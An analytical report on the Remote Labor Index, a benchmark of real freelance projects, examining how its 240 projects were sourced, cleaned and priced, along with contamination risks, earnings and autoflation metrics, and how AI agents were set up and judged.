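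Upwork's own research is more positive. Its *In-Demand Skills 2026* found that most of the ten most-demanded skills in each major category were the same as a year earlier, and that companies were still hiring people for video editing and logo design. This is compatible with the falling counts, because the top ten skills can stay the same while the total amount of work shrinks. Upwork also has an obvious interest in reassuring freelancers and investors. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the company nevertheless cut its 2026 revenue forecast to between $730 million and $750 million, on the assumption of "a heightened pace of AI-related automation". It also blamed changes to Google search, which were sending it fewer new clients.

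AI may also be changing how clients choose among freelancers. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang trained a model that used each freelancer's profile, work history and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would win. They measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, then compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

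In the categories most exposed to AI, education, experience and reputation became about 7.8% less important than in unexposed ones, and price became about 1.1% more important. Work also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may expect AI to even out the quality of the work and so see less reason to pay for a strong record. The study is limited because it uses profiles as they stood in March 2026, which may differ from what clients saw earlier, and omits anyone who had closed their account, perhaps for lack of work.

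*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of projects and combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects also had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than those of other jobs in the same category and month, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, which suggests that clients were mainly paying for more work.

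Some of the new jobs consist of repairing what an AI has made. According to Upwork research cited by Huxiu, such projects grew by 70% in a year. For example, a client might generate the pictures for a children's book and then hire an illustrator to correct the details and make the style consistent.

The RLI is unlikely to contain much of this, because its projects date from before October 2025 and some are several years older. The set of projects is fixed, so over time it will become less like the work clients are ordering.

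## How the projects were collected and cleaned

Most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers. The researchers advertised on Upwork, hired 358 freelancers and bought 550 samples of their work, at an average of $41 each. They added some projects from other sources, reviewed everything several times and kept 240.

The RLI team could instead have asked experts to write new tasks, as OpenAI did for GDPval. In Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* (2025), Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research and a senior author on the RLI paper, said that people mostly invent tasks to challenge AI models on specific abilities, and that real tasks are quite different. For example, someone testing whether a model can read floor plans might write a task whose only challenge is a difficult plan. The real client in the apartment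 project also wanted furniture sizes in feet and inches on a plan drawn in metres.

### Buying old work

The researchers published one job post for each eligible category of work, either 43 or 45 in total, since the paper gives both counts. The freelancers they hired sent in a finished job with its brief and input files, and usually reported how long it had taken and what it had cost. The researchers paid $15 to $200 for each sample.

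At the average price, all 550 samples cost about $22,550. Commissioning just the final 240 projects would have cost about $144,000 at the prices the professionals reported. Buying old work therefore let the researchers include long, expensive jobs that they might not have been able to commission.

The freelancers had verified Upwork accounts and specialised in the kinds of work the researchers were looking for. Mazeika and colleagues report that the freelancers had, on average, worked 2,341 hours on Upwork, completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364. If the hours cover all the jobs, that is about 26 hours per job, close to the average of 28.9 hours for the projects in the RLI. The projects they sold therefore seem to have been fairly typical of their work in length.

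Brand and Burnham read these averages as minimums, writing that all the freelancers had at least 2,000 hours and $23,000 in earnings when they completed the projects. The paper doesn't support this. An average can include many beginners. Nine freelancers who had earned $5,000 each and one who had earned about $189,000 would have the same average earnings. The figures also appear to describe the freelancers when the researchers hired them, but some had done the jobs years earlier, when they had less experience.

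Upwork's own researchers did set a minimum for the freelancers they hired to check jobs and grade the AI's work in *UpBench*, a benchmark built from 322 jobs on the platform (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Every freelancer had a satisfaction score of 100% and one of Upwork's top-rated badges.

The RLI averages also include many freelancers whose work isn't in the benchmark. The 358 freelancers supplied at most 214 of the final projects, so at least 144 freelancers contributed none.

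### Where the 240 projects came from

The job posts produced 207 projects. Mazeika and colleagues also wanted some of the "long tail" of digital work, the many kinds of job that each come up rarely. They got seven projects by hiring freelancers to supply samples from outside Upwork's categories and by commissioning some custom work.

The researchers then looked beyond Upwork for good examples of digital work online and contacted the creators. They kept a work only if its creator gave permission and said how long it had taken and what the labour was worth. This produced another 33 projects.

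| Source | Projects | What the professionals supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers hired through the category job posts | 207 | Samples of past work |
| Freelancers hired for unlisted kinds of work or custom commissions | 7 | Past samples or new work |
| Authors of work found online | 33 | Existing work, with its time and value |
| Total of the three figures | 247 | |

The total should be 240, and the paper doesn't explain the seven extra projects. The middle row also has seven projects, and 207 and 33 make 240, so the figure of 33 may already include those seven. However, Mazeika and colleagues call the 33 projects "additional", which suggests they counted the seven separately. They may instead have removed seven projects late in the review and forgotten to update the earlier counts. Either way, between 200 and 207 of the final projects, or about 85%, came from the job posts.

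Many descriptions of the RLI leave out the 15% of projects that did not come from Upwork freelancers. Brand and Burnham describe the tasks as projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, and Scale Labs names the 358 Upwork freelancers as the source of the whole set. Some of those freelancers' projects may also have been done outside Upwork, because the researchers asked for samples of past work, which could include jobs for clients met elsewhere.

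The researchers rejected more than six in ten of the freelancers' 550 samples, since at most 214 of them are in the final set. Scale Labs also writes that the researchers filtered 550 projects down to 240, which suggests that 44% survived, but the 240 include works found online that weren't among the 550.

Not all the projects were jobs for clients, and Mazeika and colleagues claim only that clients paid for most of them. The custom work was done for the researchers, and the people who made the online works may have made some of them for their portfolios or for fun. Some of the recorded costs are a professional's estimate of a fair price for redoing the work, so Scale AI overstated the total when it announced that the freelancers had "earned" the full $143,991.

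A work made without a client has no original brief, so someone had to write one to fit the finished piece, whereas a freelance job normally starts with the brief. Such works probably make up only a small share of the RLI, but the paper gives no exact number.

### Permission to use the work

A freelancer who has finished a job on Upwork doesn't necessarily have the right to resell the work. According to Terms.Law's *Upwork's Terms* (2023), the marketplace's default contract terms give the client ownership after paying in full. The limits on the client's own materials are even tighter. In an Upwork forum thread that Ryan H (2017) started, a later poster quotes a clause that lets the freelancer use these materials only for the job itself. The client can withdraw that permission at any time.

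The defaults apply only if the two sides haven't agreed otherwise, according to a reply Pavel E (2021) received on the same forum. A freelancer could therefore have kept the rights under a different contract or asked the client for permission later.

Mazeika and colleagues included a project only if the freelancer explicitly confirmed having the right to sell it. This precaution was sensible, but it relied on the freelancer's word. Some freelancers may have agreed to a small sale without rereading an old contract.

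The need for permission probably also affected which jobs the researchers could get. A freelancer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't sell the files, and companies with unreleased products or sensitive data are more likely to ask for one. The RLI may therefore contain relatively few jobs for such clients.

For the unusual projects outside the main collection, the researchers either bought the work or got the author's permission to link to it. The ten public projects needed broader permission because the Center for AI Safety offers them for download, as *rli-public-set*, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, even commercially.

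### The cleaning rules

The researchers wanted each project to be a package that someone with no knowledge of the original job could complete. They kept a project only if it met all of these conditions after cleaning:

- The brief and input files contain everything the worker needs to know.
- The files don't reveal sensitive personal information about the client.
- The human deliverable completes the job to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.
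- The input files are of high quality.
- The project stays as close as possible to what the freelancer sent, with the client's wording where possible.
- The brief has the three standard headings.
- Every input file and human deliverable opens in the evaluators' viewer, if necessary after conversion to another format.

When something was missing or unclear, the researchers contacted the freelancer. If an image was a screenshot or had a low resolution, they asked for a better copy. They then put all the accepted projects into the same format and checked them again, removing a few that still didn't work. They also rejected projects that turned out to break the exclusion rules.

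To hide clients' identities, the researchers blurred faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. If a client's logo appears in an input file and at the end of the finished video, both need the same replacement, or the human deliverable will no longer match its brief. Skyline Tree Services, the company in the tree-care advertisement, may be one of the invented names.

Brand and Burnham suspect that removing private information also tends to simplify the data. For instance, a plain invented logo could be easier to animate than the detailed one it replaced. A blurred face or a clumsy replacement could also make the professional's work look a little worse than it did to the client, which would help the AI in the comparison. Both effects are probably small for a 3D model of earbuds but larger for a company brochure full of names and photographs.

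Mazeika and colleagues note that the condition about the human deliverable was often easy to meet because a client had already paid for the work. But payment shows only that the client accepted the final version, possibly after several rounds of changes. The AI gets one attempt, but its work may be compared with a freelancer's third draft. Unless the freelancer added the client's comments to the brief, the human also had information that the AI doesn't.

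### Repairing a brief or rejecting the job

A brief had to be both complete and faithful to the client's request, but these conditions can conflict because clients often forget to mention something. The RLI researchers asked the freelancer to fill the gaps, so a brief may contain things the client never wrote.

Yi and colleagues took the other approach for UpBench. They kept Upwork's original job posts and attachments, and had freelancers judge whether each job had enough information for someone to do it without substantial questions. The reviewers checked for several common faults:

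- a client who mentions 12 documents but attaches only a few as examples
- a link that no longer works
- work that requires the client's account on a service such as Shopify, which hosts online shops
- a missing product name or other essential detail

A second freelancer then verified the jobs that qualified. The reviewers did not see the finished work or the messages between the client and the original freelancer. This protected people's privacy, but it meant the reviewers could not recover missing details.

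Yi and colleagues used only fixed-price jobs with a single payment stage, because the scope of hourly work is often unclear. As Upwork employees, they could also confirm from the company's records that each client had paid. The Remote Labor Index has no such records and relies on what the professionals reported.

UpBench's jobs are therefore more authentic in their wording, but they are also much simpler. Yi and colleagues describe them as well-defined and low in complexity, as one would expect of jobs that a stranger can do from the post alone. A client who wants a whole apartment redesigned, for example, is unlikely to include every measurement in the first post.

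The choice of jobs makes a large difference to AI scores. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the UpBench jobs on its first attempt, compared with at most 1.7% of the RLI projects. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model than the one in the RLI's first tests, completed 39.8% of the UpBench jobs. The scoring also differed, since UpBench's graders used a checklist for each job and had no professional's version to compare with the AI's work. UpBench also has no projects from Upwork's Design and Creative group, which provides much of the RLI. Both benchmarks consist largely of real freelance jobs, so readers can infer little about a benchmark's difficulty from that description alone.

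### Briefs from memory, for $41

The freelancers had to find the files for an old job, supply a brief, and report how many hours the job took and its price. The $41 they were paid may be reasonable for an hour or two of this work, but it gave them little reason to search through months of messages for the client's exact words.

Brand and Burnham worry that task writers without enough incentive may leave out some of the nuance of real work. They don't know what the people who wrote tasks for GDPval and APEX-Agents earned, and they can't say whether the RLI is worse in this respect. The public samples from all three benchmarks generally looked reasonable to them.

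The problem should be less serious for the RLI than for a benchmark of invented tasks, because most of its freelancers submitted work that a client had ordered and accepted. Low pay could still make the briefs and the reported hours less accurate.

A brief written after the work was done may include answers that the client gave only later, which makes the project easier for an AI. It may also present the freelancer's own choices as the client's requirements, which makes the project harder, because the AI has to follow decisions that the freelancer was free to make. The Mega Merge brief, for example, names two tools for the game's physics. These might have come from a client who knew about game development, or from a developer describing how they had approached the job.

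However, a detailed brief doesn't prove that it was written in hindsight. Yi and colleagues found that clients on Upwork often combine a short summary with exact demands, such as "6 advantages and 3 disadvantages, <42 characters each". Unlike the briefs printed in the RLI paper, their posts also frequently mention deadlines and how the client wants to keep in touch.

Liu told Tech Brew that AI models still have trouble with ambiguous requirements in briefs. The cleaning probably removed ambiguity caused by clients forgetting to give a measurement or attach a photograph, but it left ambiguity about taste, such as how a "satisfying" sound should sound. The projects in the RLI are therefore more complete than many real requests, but the AI still has to guess at some things that a human freelancer could settle by asking the client.

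The freelancers also chose which jobs to offer, and they would probably pick ones that had gone well and for which they still had all the files. The researchers then rejected any project whose deliverable wasn't good enough, so jobs that ended in a dispute or a refund are unlikely to be in the set. The test therefore compares the AI's work with successful freelance work, which is a higher standard than the average result a client gets from hiring someone.

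### Keeping the answers away from AI systems

A benchmark loses its value if the AI has already seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen when a developer includes the test material in a model's training data, perhaps by accident, or when an agent with web access finds the finished work online during the test.

The researchers' main protection is to keep 230 projects private. They have published the other ten, together with the code for the evaluators' viewer, so that outsiders can see what the work looks like. Keeping projects private also protects clients, in case the cleaning missed something that could identify them, but it means outsiders can check the cleaning on only about 4% of the projects.

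Mazeika and colleagues also state that none of the project descriptions are searchable, so an agent can't find a project by putting its brief into a search engine. Some of the works found online are still on the web, but according to the paper, nobody can download them there in a form that would pass as the full deliverable. For example, an author might show a finished animation on a portfolio site without the 3D models that the brief also asks for. The researchers also gave these projects a blocklist of websites that the agents can't visit.

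Brand and Burnham point out that blocklists have gaps, because an archive or another website may have a copy of a blocked page. They still expect leaked answers to have a fairly small effect on the scores, since most RLI projects don't seem to depend on specific information from the web.

The work from the freelancers' past jobs may also be online. Clients order advertisements, logos and games to publish them, and freelancers often show their best work in a portfolio. The invented company names make this work harder to find, because an agent that searches for the name in the brief won't find the real client. A published advertisement also lacks the working files that many briefs require.

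Each test sends the private briefs and input files to the company that runs the AI model. The agents under test don't receive the human deliverables, but the Center for AI Safety also tried out an automated judge, another AI agent that opened both those deliverables and the AI's work. If an outside company ran the model behind the judge and kept the files, it would have the human deliverables as well as the briefs and input files. Even the briefs and input files alone would help a developer train a model for these particular jobs.

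The ten public projects carry the greatest risk because anyone can download both the brief and the professional's finished work. The download page has recorded 663 downloads in one month. Scale Labs acknowledges that future models may accidentally train on these projects, and says it avoids the problem by basing all official scores on the 230 private ones.

The published scores don't fit that account. GPT-5.5's rate of 6.25% is exactly 15 projects out of 240. Out of 230, 14 projects would give 6.09% and 15 would give 6.52%. The other scores in the same table also match whole numbers of projects out of 240 but not 230, so the public projects apparently do count. If a future model had learned all ten answers and would otherwise have failed those projects, its automation rate would rise by 4.2 percentage points, more than the best agent's entire score in October 2025. The researchers could remove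 this risk by excluding the public projects from the calculation, which would barely change the existing results.

Leaks matter more the longer a benchmark is in use, and the Center for AI Safety plans to keep testing major new models on the RLI. Yi and colleagues plan to add new jobs to UpBench regularly, which keeps the work up to date and makes old leaks less important, but a higher score may then mean only that the new jobs are easier. The RLI keeps the same projects so that its scores remain comparable from year to year, which makes secrecy much more important.

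## What the projects cost and how long they took

The projects had a median cost of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. The means that Mazeika and colleagues report are much higher because a few very large jobs raise them.

| | Median | Mean | Largest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200 | $632.60 | $22,500 | $143,991 |
| Working time | 11.5 hours | 28.9 hours | 450 hours | over 6,000 hours |

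The $22,500 project accounts for almost 16% of the projects' total cost. Without it, the mean cost would fall to about $535, while the median would barely change. The longest project amounts to about 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. The most expensive project and the longest one may be the same job, which would then have paid exactly $50 an hour, but the paper doesn't connect them.

All these figures describe the original work, not the average of $41 that the researchers later paid for a copy of it.

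### Where "$10,000 and 100 hours" comes from

Some descriptions make the projects sound far bigger. In *What the 2.5% Success Rate on the Remote Labor Index Means...*, Penn (2026) writes that the AI receives a project "valued in the thousands of dollars and hundreds of hours of work".

The mistaken idea that the largest projects were typical probably comes from a caption in the RLI paper, under two charts of the projects' costs and completion times. It describes costs "reaching over $10,000" and times reaching over 100 hours. Both figures are the top of a range, which a reader who overlooks the word "reaching" will miss. The caption also gives the total hours and total value, but the mean and median appear only in the text.

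The mean can also mislead, though less badly. Brand and Burnham summarise the RLI as multimedia projects that take people several days. That fits the mean of 28.9 hours, about three and a half working days, but the median project took less than half as long.

### How rare the largest projects are

The paper doesn't state how many projects cost more than $10,000 or took more than 100 hours, but the mean, the median and its description of the data's shape are enough to estimate both numbers.

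According to Mazeika and colleagues, costs and times both roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means their logarithms form a bell curve. The median cost is $200, and a job at a quarter of that price ($50) is about as common as one at four times that price ($800). An ordinary bell curve is symmetric by difference instead of ratio, so as many adults are 10 cm taller than average as 10 cm shorter. Costs can't follow that pattern, because some jobs cost many thousands of dollars and none cost less than $0.

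Two numbers fix such a distribution: the median, and the standard deviation of the logarithms, usually written *s*, which measures how widely the values spread. The mean and the median together reveal *s*, because in a log-normal distribution

mean ÷ median = exp(s² ÷ 2)

The mean cost of $632.60 is 3.16 times the median of $200, which gives an *s* of about 1.52. A price of $10,000 is 50 times the median. The natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91, and 3.91 ÷ 1.52 puts that price about 2.6 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. About 0.5% of the curve lies above that point.

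The mean project time, 28.9 hours, is 2.51 times the median of 11.5 hours, so *s* is about 1.36 for time. By the same steps, 100 hours is 1.6 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, and between 5% and 6% of projects should take longer than that.

The table uses this method to estimate figures for some other sizes. The estimates are based on the shape of the distribution, not on counts from the paper, and cover only the projects with a known price (about 228) or a known time (about 202).

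| Size of project | Estimated share | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Over $500 | 27% | 62 |
| Over $1,000 | 14% | 33 |
| Over $10,000 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Over 40 hours | 18% | 36 |
| Over 100 hours | 5.6% | 11 |

Perhaps one project in the set cost more than $10,000. About one in seven cost more than $1,000, and about one in 18 took more than 100 hours, so Penn's description fits only a small minority of the projects.

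The largest projects offer a rough check on the method. Among 202 projects with this distribution of times, the longest would typically take about 450 hours, which is what the paper reports. The method is less accurate for cost. It predicts that the most expensive project would cost about $13,000, but the actual figure is $22,500. The $22,500 project also inflates the mean and therefore the estimate of *s*. Leaving it out lowers the estimated share of projects above $10,000 from 0.5% to 0.3%, but either figure amounts to about one project out of 202.

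The data also have peaks rather than following a smooth curve, because freelancers often round their figures and fixed-price jobs cluster at whole numbers. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless says the times follow a "clean log-normal distribution".

### What the professionals reported

The professionals told the researchers how many hours they had spent and what the job had cost, in some cases years after doing the work. Nobody timed the work for the RLI. When someone gave a range, the researchers took the midpoint, so "10 to 20 hours" became 15.

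A project's cost is usually the amount in US dollars that the freelancer earned from the job. Otherwise it is the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for recreating the work from scratch. The two could differ a good deal for the same work. For example, a beginner might accept $50 for a logo to win a first client and later, with more experience, consider $300 a fair price. The paper doesn't report how many of the costs are estimates.

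Mazeika and colleagues argue that the costs are accurate because they often represent money that a client actually paid. This is reasonable, since people tend to remember what they were paid and can look it up in their account. The argument is weaker for the hours, because a freelancer who charged a fixed price had no need to track time and would have to estimate it from memory.

The researchers didn't adjust the prices for inflation, so they conclude that the figures probably understate what the work is worth now. Most of the projects with known completion dates were finished within the previous five years. If prices in general had risen by 20% since a $200 job, for example, the same job would cost $240 today. But freelance rates don't necessarily follow other prices, and they may have fallen for work that AI now does cheaply.

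### Projects without a price or a time

The researchers have a cost for 95% of the projects and a completion time for 84%. They have neither for 5%, the same share that lacks a cost, so every project without a cost seems to lack a time too. About 26 projects have a cost but no time.

The published total of $143,991 covers about 228 of the 240 projects, although Scale AI presented it as the combined earnings from all of them. At the mean of $632.60 per project, all 240 would have cost $151,824. Dividing the total by the mean gives 227.6, almost exactly 95% of 240. The result should be a whole number, so somebody may have updated one figure without the other.

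The published total of "over 6,000" hours is harder to reconcile with the average of 28.9 hours per project. About 202 projects have a completion time, which gives a total of roughly 5,800 hours. Reaching 6,000 would take about 208. This difference is small and matters less than the missing times for the other 38 or so projects. If those took as long on average as the timed ones, the full set represents about 6,900 hours of work.

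Most of the missing times are probably for past freelance jobs, because works found online had to include both a time and a value. If so, nearly one in five of those jobs has no recorded time.

### Do the prices support the times?

Mazeika and colleagues plotted cost against time on logarithmic scales for the projects that had data on both. They found a correlation of 0.785, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that all the points lie on a straight line. If the researchers calculated it from the logarithms, as the chart suggests, differences in time account for about 62% of the variation in cost (0.785 squared).

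Brand and Burnham warn that the self-reported times may be biased, but they take the correlation between time and cost as a sign that the times are somewhat realistic. The freelancers are unlikely to have simply invented their hours, since invented hours would not track cost so closely.

The correlation is much weaker evidence that the hours are right. If every freelancer had reported double the true hours, all the points on the chart would move by the same distance and the correlation would still be 0.785. Price and hours are also not independent. On an hourly contract, the price is the number of hours multiplied by a rate, so the two would correlate even if the freelancer had billed for too many hours. And a freelancer who remembered earning $300 but not how long the job took might divide $300 by their usual rate to estimate the hours.

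Longer projects tended to cost more, but not always. The apartment redesign was the most expensive of the ten public projects and took 22 hours, while the earbuds animations cost less and took 60 hours.

### What the work paid per hour

Dividing the mean cost by the mean time gives about $22 an hour, and dividing the median cost by the median time gives about $17. Neither figure is a true average wage, because the costs and times come from slightly different sets of projects and a median price divided by a median time is not the same as the median hourly rate. Calculating a true average would require the price and time of each project, which the researchers have not published for the private ones.

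The spread around these figures must be wide. If cost and time both follow log-normal distributions with the published correlation, about two thirds of the projects paid between $7 and $45 an hour. This range is also an estimate, and errors in the reported hours would make it wider than the real one.

Full-time skilled freelancers had a median income of $85,000 in Upwork's 2025 survey. That is about $41 an hour for someone who works 40 hours a week all year, roughly twice the rate implied by the RLI.

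Several things could explain the gap. The freelancers who sold their work to the researchers may have been less experienced than those in the survey or have lived in countries with lower wages. Designers may earn less than the consultants and programmers who also count as skilled freelancers. Some freelancers may have reported all the time they spent on a job, including revisions they couldn't charge for. Full-time freelancers rarely bill 40 hours every week, so their rate for paid hours is probably above $41, which would make the gap larger.

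Whatever the explanation, these weren't especially well-paid jobs. An AI that did them all would be competing mainly with people who charge modest rates.

### Upwork jobs and other benchmarks

Mazeika and colleagues compared the length of the RLI's projects with that of ordinary freelance jobs. They looked up the hours worked and dollars earned on 275 jobs completed by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers. The average time per job matched the RLI's average.

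This evidence is useful because the hours come from records on Upwork rather than from memory, but it is imprecise. If times on Upwork vary as much as those in the RLI, chance could easily move the average of 275 jobs by eight hours in either direction. The margin is probably wider, because the sample has only 60 freelancers and one freelancer's jobs tend to resemble each other.

The paper overstates the similarity by calling this a match with the "true Upwork distribution". Two sets of jobs can have the same average even if one consists mostly of medium-sized jobs and the other of many small jobs and a few enormous ones. The researchers also collected the sample's costs, but they report a match only for time. In addition, a job on Upwork can be a contract that runs for months, whereas the RLI was meant to exclude continuing roles.

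The RLI's projects are much longer than the tasks in comparable benchmarks. Brand and Burnham give these averages:

| Benchmark | Average human time | How its makers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| RLI | 29 hours | Professionals reported the time they had spent |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts did the tasks |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Experts did a sample of the tasks |

The RLI's average completion time is more than 14 times that of APEX-Agents. Part of the difference may come from how the benchmarks' makers measured time. An expert who does a task for a benchmark receives complete instructions and can work straight through, while a freelancer's total may include waiting for a client's comments and making changes. A few very long projects also raise the RLI's average. Its median of 11.5 hours is much closer to GDPval's mean of seven, though a median and a mean aren't strictly comparable.

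The gap in value is probably narrower than the gap in time. Brand and Burnham note that two hours with an experienced corporate lawyer could cost more than the roughly $600 that clients paid for the average RLI project, and the median project cost even less. A long task in one benchmark is therefore not necessarily worth more than a short one in another. Long hours for a person also don't reliably indicate that the work will be hard for an AI.

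### Dollars earned

The automation rate counts every project equally, but Mazeika and colleagues also weight an agent's successes by price. Their "dollars earned" measure is the sum of the human prices of the projects an agent completed to an acceptable standard. An agent that completes a $150 logo and a $400 report and fails everything else has earned $550.

Nobody paid the agents, and the measure excludes the cost of running them. OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer* had already used a similar monetary measure for AI models' performance on software jobs.

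An agent that completed every project would earn $143,991, counting projects without a known price as $0. The agents tested in October 2025 earned far less. The number of projects in this table is each published automation rate multiplied by 240.

| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Share of the total | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
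| GPT-5, typing commands | 4 | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5, using a desktop | 2 | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Grok 4 and the desktop version of GPT-5 have the same total earnings from different numbers of projects, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* gives the best agent's earnings as $1,810, but the paper and Scale AI's announcement both give $1,720, a difference that doesn't affect the result.

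Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. Its six projects were worth $287 on average, which is more than the median project, so they were not unusually cheap. But their average was well below the mean for all projects. Six projects at the mean price would have brought in about $3,800, or 2.6% of the total.

Most of the money is in a small number of projects. By the log-normal estimate, the most expensive tenth of the projects accounts for nearly 60% of the total value, and the cheaper half for only about 6%. An agent that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of nearly 50% but earn very little of the money. An agent that completes a few projects at random will probably miss the few expensive ones, and so earn a smaller share of the money than of the projects.

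This also makes dollars earned a noisy way to compare agents. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have had an automation rate of 0.4% but earned 13 times as much as Manus. In the actual results, GPT-5 working through typed commands earned more than Grok 4, although it completed one fewer project.

For newer models, the Center for AI Safety has focused on the automation rate. The best rate from July 2026, 15.8%, corresponds to 38 projects, which would be worth $7,600 at the median price or about $24,000 at the mean price. Their actual value depends heavily on whether they include any of the most expensive projects.

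### Autoflation

The other measure based on prices is "autoflation". It treats the RLI like the basket of goods in an inflation index and measures how much cheaper the whole basket becomes when clients can use AI. For each project, the client takes whichever acceptable version costs least, the professional's or one made by any of the tested agents. Autoflation is the percentage saved compared with paying professionals for everything:

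autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lowest acceptable costs ÷ sum of the human costs)

If an agent fails a project, the formula sets the cost of that agent's version to infinity, so it can never be the cheapest. When all the agents fail, the client pays the human freelancer's price and saves nothing.

Suppose the basket contains only three projects and two agents have attempted them:

| Project | Human cost | Agent A | Agent B | Lowest acceptable cost |
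|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $200 | $2 | $5 | $2 |
| Dashboard | $500 | Failed | $10 | $10 |
| Product animation | $2,300 | Failed | Failed | $2,300 |
| Total | $3,000 | | | $2,312 |

The basket now costs $2,312 instead of $3,000, so autoflation is 1 − 2,312 ÷ 3,000, or about 23%. Agent B completed two of the three projects, but the one it didn't complete accounted for most of the cost.

Scale Labs lists a measure called "Cost Savings" instead of the paper's autoflation. It describes this as the percentage saved by using one agent, averaged across all the projects. In the example, Agent B saves 97.5% on the logo, 98% on the dashboard and nothing on the animation, for an average of 65%. The autoflation formula would give only 23% for Agent B alone. Scale Labs may have described the same measure loosely, but if it used a different calculation, its figures can't be compared directly with the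 paper's.

Autoflation combines the results of all the agents, so adding another can raise it but never lower it. If evaluators wrongly accept an AI's version of a $5,000 project, autoflation rises by more than three percentage points, and the error remains even if every later agent fails the project. To guard against this, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful.

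Mazeika and colleagues plot autoflation in a chart, but in the text they say only that it was close to the floor. An article on the website Neurohive puts it at about 4% in October 2025. If the chart covers only the seven agents in the earnings table, that figure is barely possible. Together those agents earned $6,626, or 4.6% of the total value, so they could have reached 4% only if they had succeeded on almost entirely different projects. If the chart also includes older agents, the overlap could be larger.

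The autoflation formula also leaves out some costs that a real client would face, because it counts the cost of an AI deliverable only when the attempt succeeds. Each deliverable in the 2025 tests cost $2.34 to produce on average, which is very little compared with a $200 fee. But a client who gave all 240 projects to Manus first, and hired a professional whenever it failed, would also pay for 234 failures. At the average cost, all the attempts would come to about $560, a third of the $1,720 that Manus earned.

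Somebody would also have to check the work. The RLI's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge one AI deliverable, which adds up to about 46 hours for 240 projects. At $22 an hour, the checking would cost about $1,000, nearly all of the remaining saving. A client would save more by giving the AI only the jobs it seemed likely to manage.

The cost of running agents became more important in 2026. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents a budget of up to $50 per project, and up to $150 for Fable 5, the Anthropic model with the best score. It set these limits high enough that most attempts would finish without reaching them. By the log-normal estimate, freelancers did about four in ten of the priced projects for less than $150. If Fable 5 used its full budget on a $100 job and produced acceptable work, its automation rate would go up, but the client would have paid $50 less for the freelancer.

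## How the AI agents received the projects and how their work was judged

In October 2025, an AI agent started each project in the Remote Labor Index with the brief, the input files and short instructions. It worked alone and had one attempt. Human evaluators then compared the result with the professional's work and decided whether a client would have accepted it. By July 2026, the agents had much more time, money and software. People still judged the work, because an AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried passed far too much bad work.

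### The instructions

Most of the agents received the same basic prompt, which Mazeika and colleagues print in their paper. The researchers told the agent to read the brief, make only the deliverables described, put them in a zip file and send a download link, and added, "Do not ask any questions." A freelancer could have asked the client with the apartment which styles of bathroom they liked, but nobody would have answered an agent that asked.

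The agents also received a list of the file formats that the evaluators' viewer could open, so that good work wouldn't fail just because the evaluators couldn't view it.

The researchers set a deadline and a spending limit, but neither appears in the printed prompts. An agent making the earbuds animations therefore couldn't plan to finish the modelling early enough to leave time for the video.

### Six agents in three kinds of set-up

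Manus and ChatGPT agent ran with their own tools, and the researchers supplied a scaffold for the other four models.

| Agent | Developer | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | Its own product |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | Its own product |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Scale AI's desktop |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | OpenHands, and separately Scale AI's desktop |
| Grok 4 | xAI | OpenHands |
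| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | OpenHands |

In OpenHands, where a model types commands, the researchers provided separate folders for the input files, the finished work and rough work. A fourth folder held three AI tools: gpt-image-1 for making and editing pictures, tts-1 for turning text into speech, and a preview version of Google's Veo 3 for making video. The researchers wrote in the prompt that the agents "should absolutely use these tools" when a project called for them. The agents also had to keep extra files, such as explanatory notes, out of the finished work.

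Scale AI's desktop was a remote computer running Ubuntu, a free operating system based on Linux. The agent could take screenshots, use the mouse and keyboard, edit files and run commands. The prompt includes instructions for what to do if the agent can't find the input files or doesn't have permission to save its work, which suggests that the researchers had run into these problems.

Scale Labs writes that all the agents had the image, speech and video tools. The paper's appendix, which is more detailed, lists these tools only for OpenHands. If the appendix is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to produce pictures and sound with code or with whatever programs were on the desktop.

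The agents also received different instructions. On the advice of early users, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to take screenshots of its files, inspect them and look for errors in its code. The published prompts for the other models don't include this instruction, although the agents commonly failed to check finished work.

The tests also took place at different times. Manus, which had the best score in the first results, did most of its projects in June 2025. It was compared with models that came out later, including OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September.

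### An hour and $2.34

On the desktop, each agent had one hour per project by default. Professionals reported a median of 11.5 hours per project, and about 4% of the projects took them less than an hour, according to the log-normal estimate.

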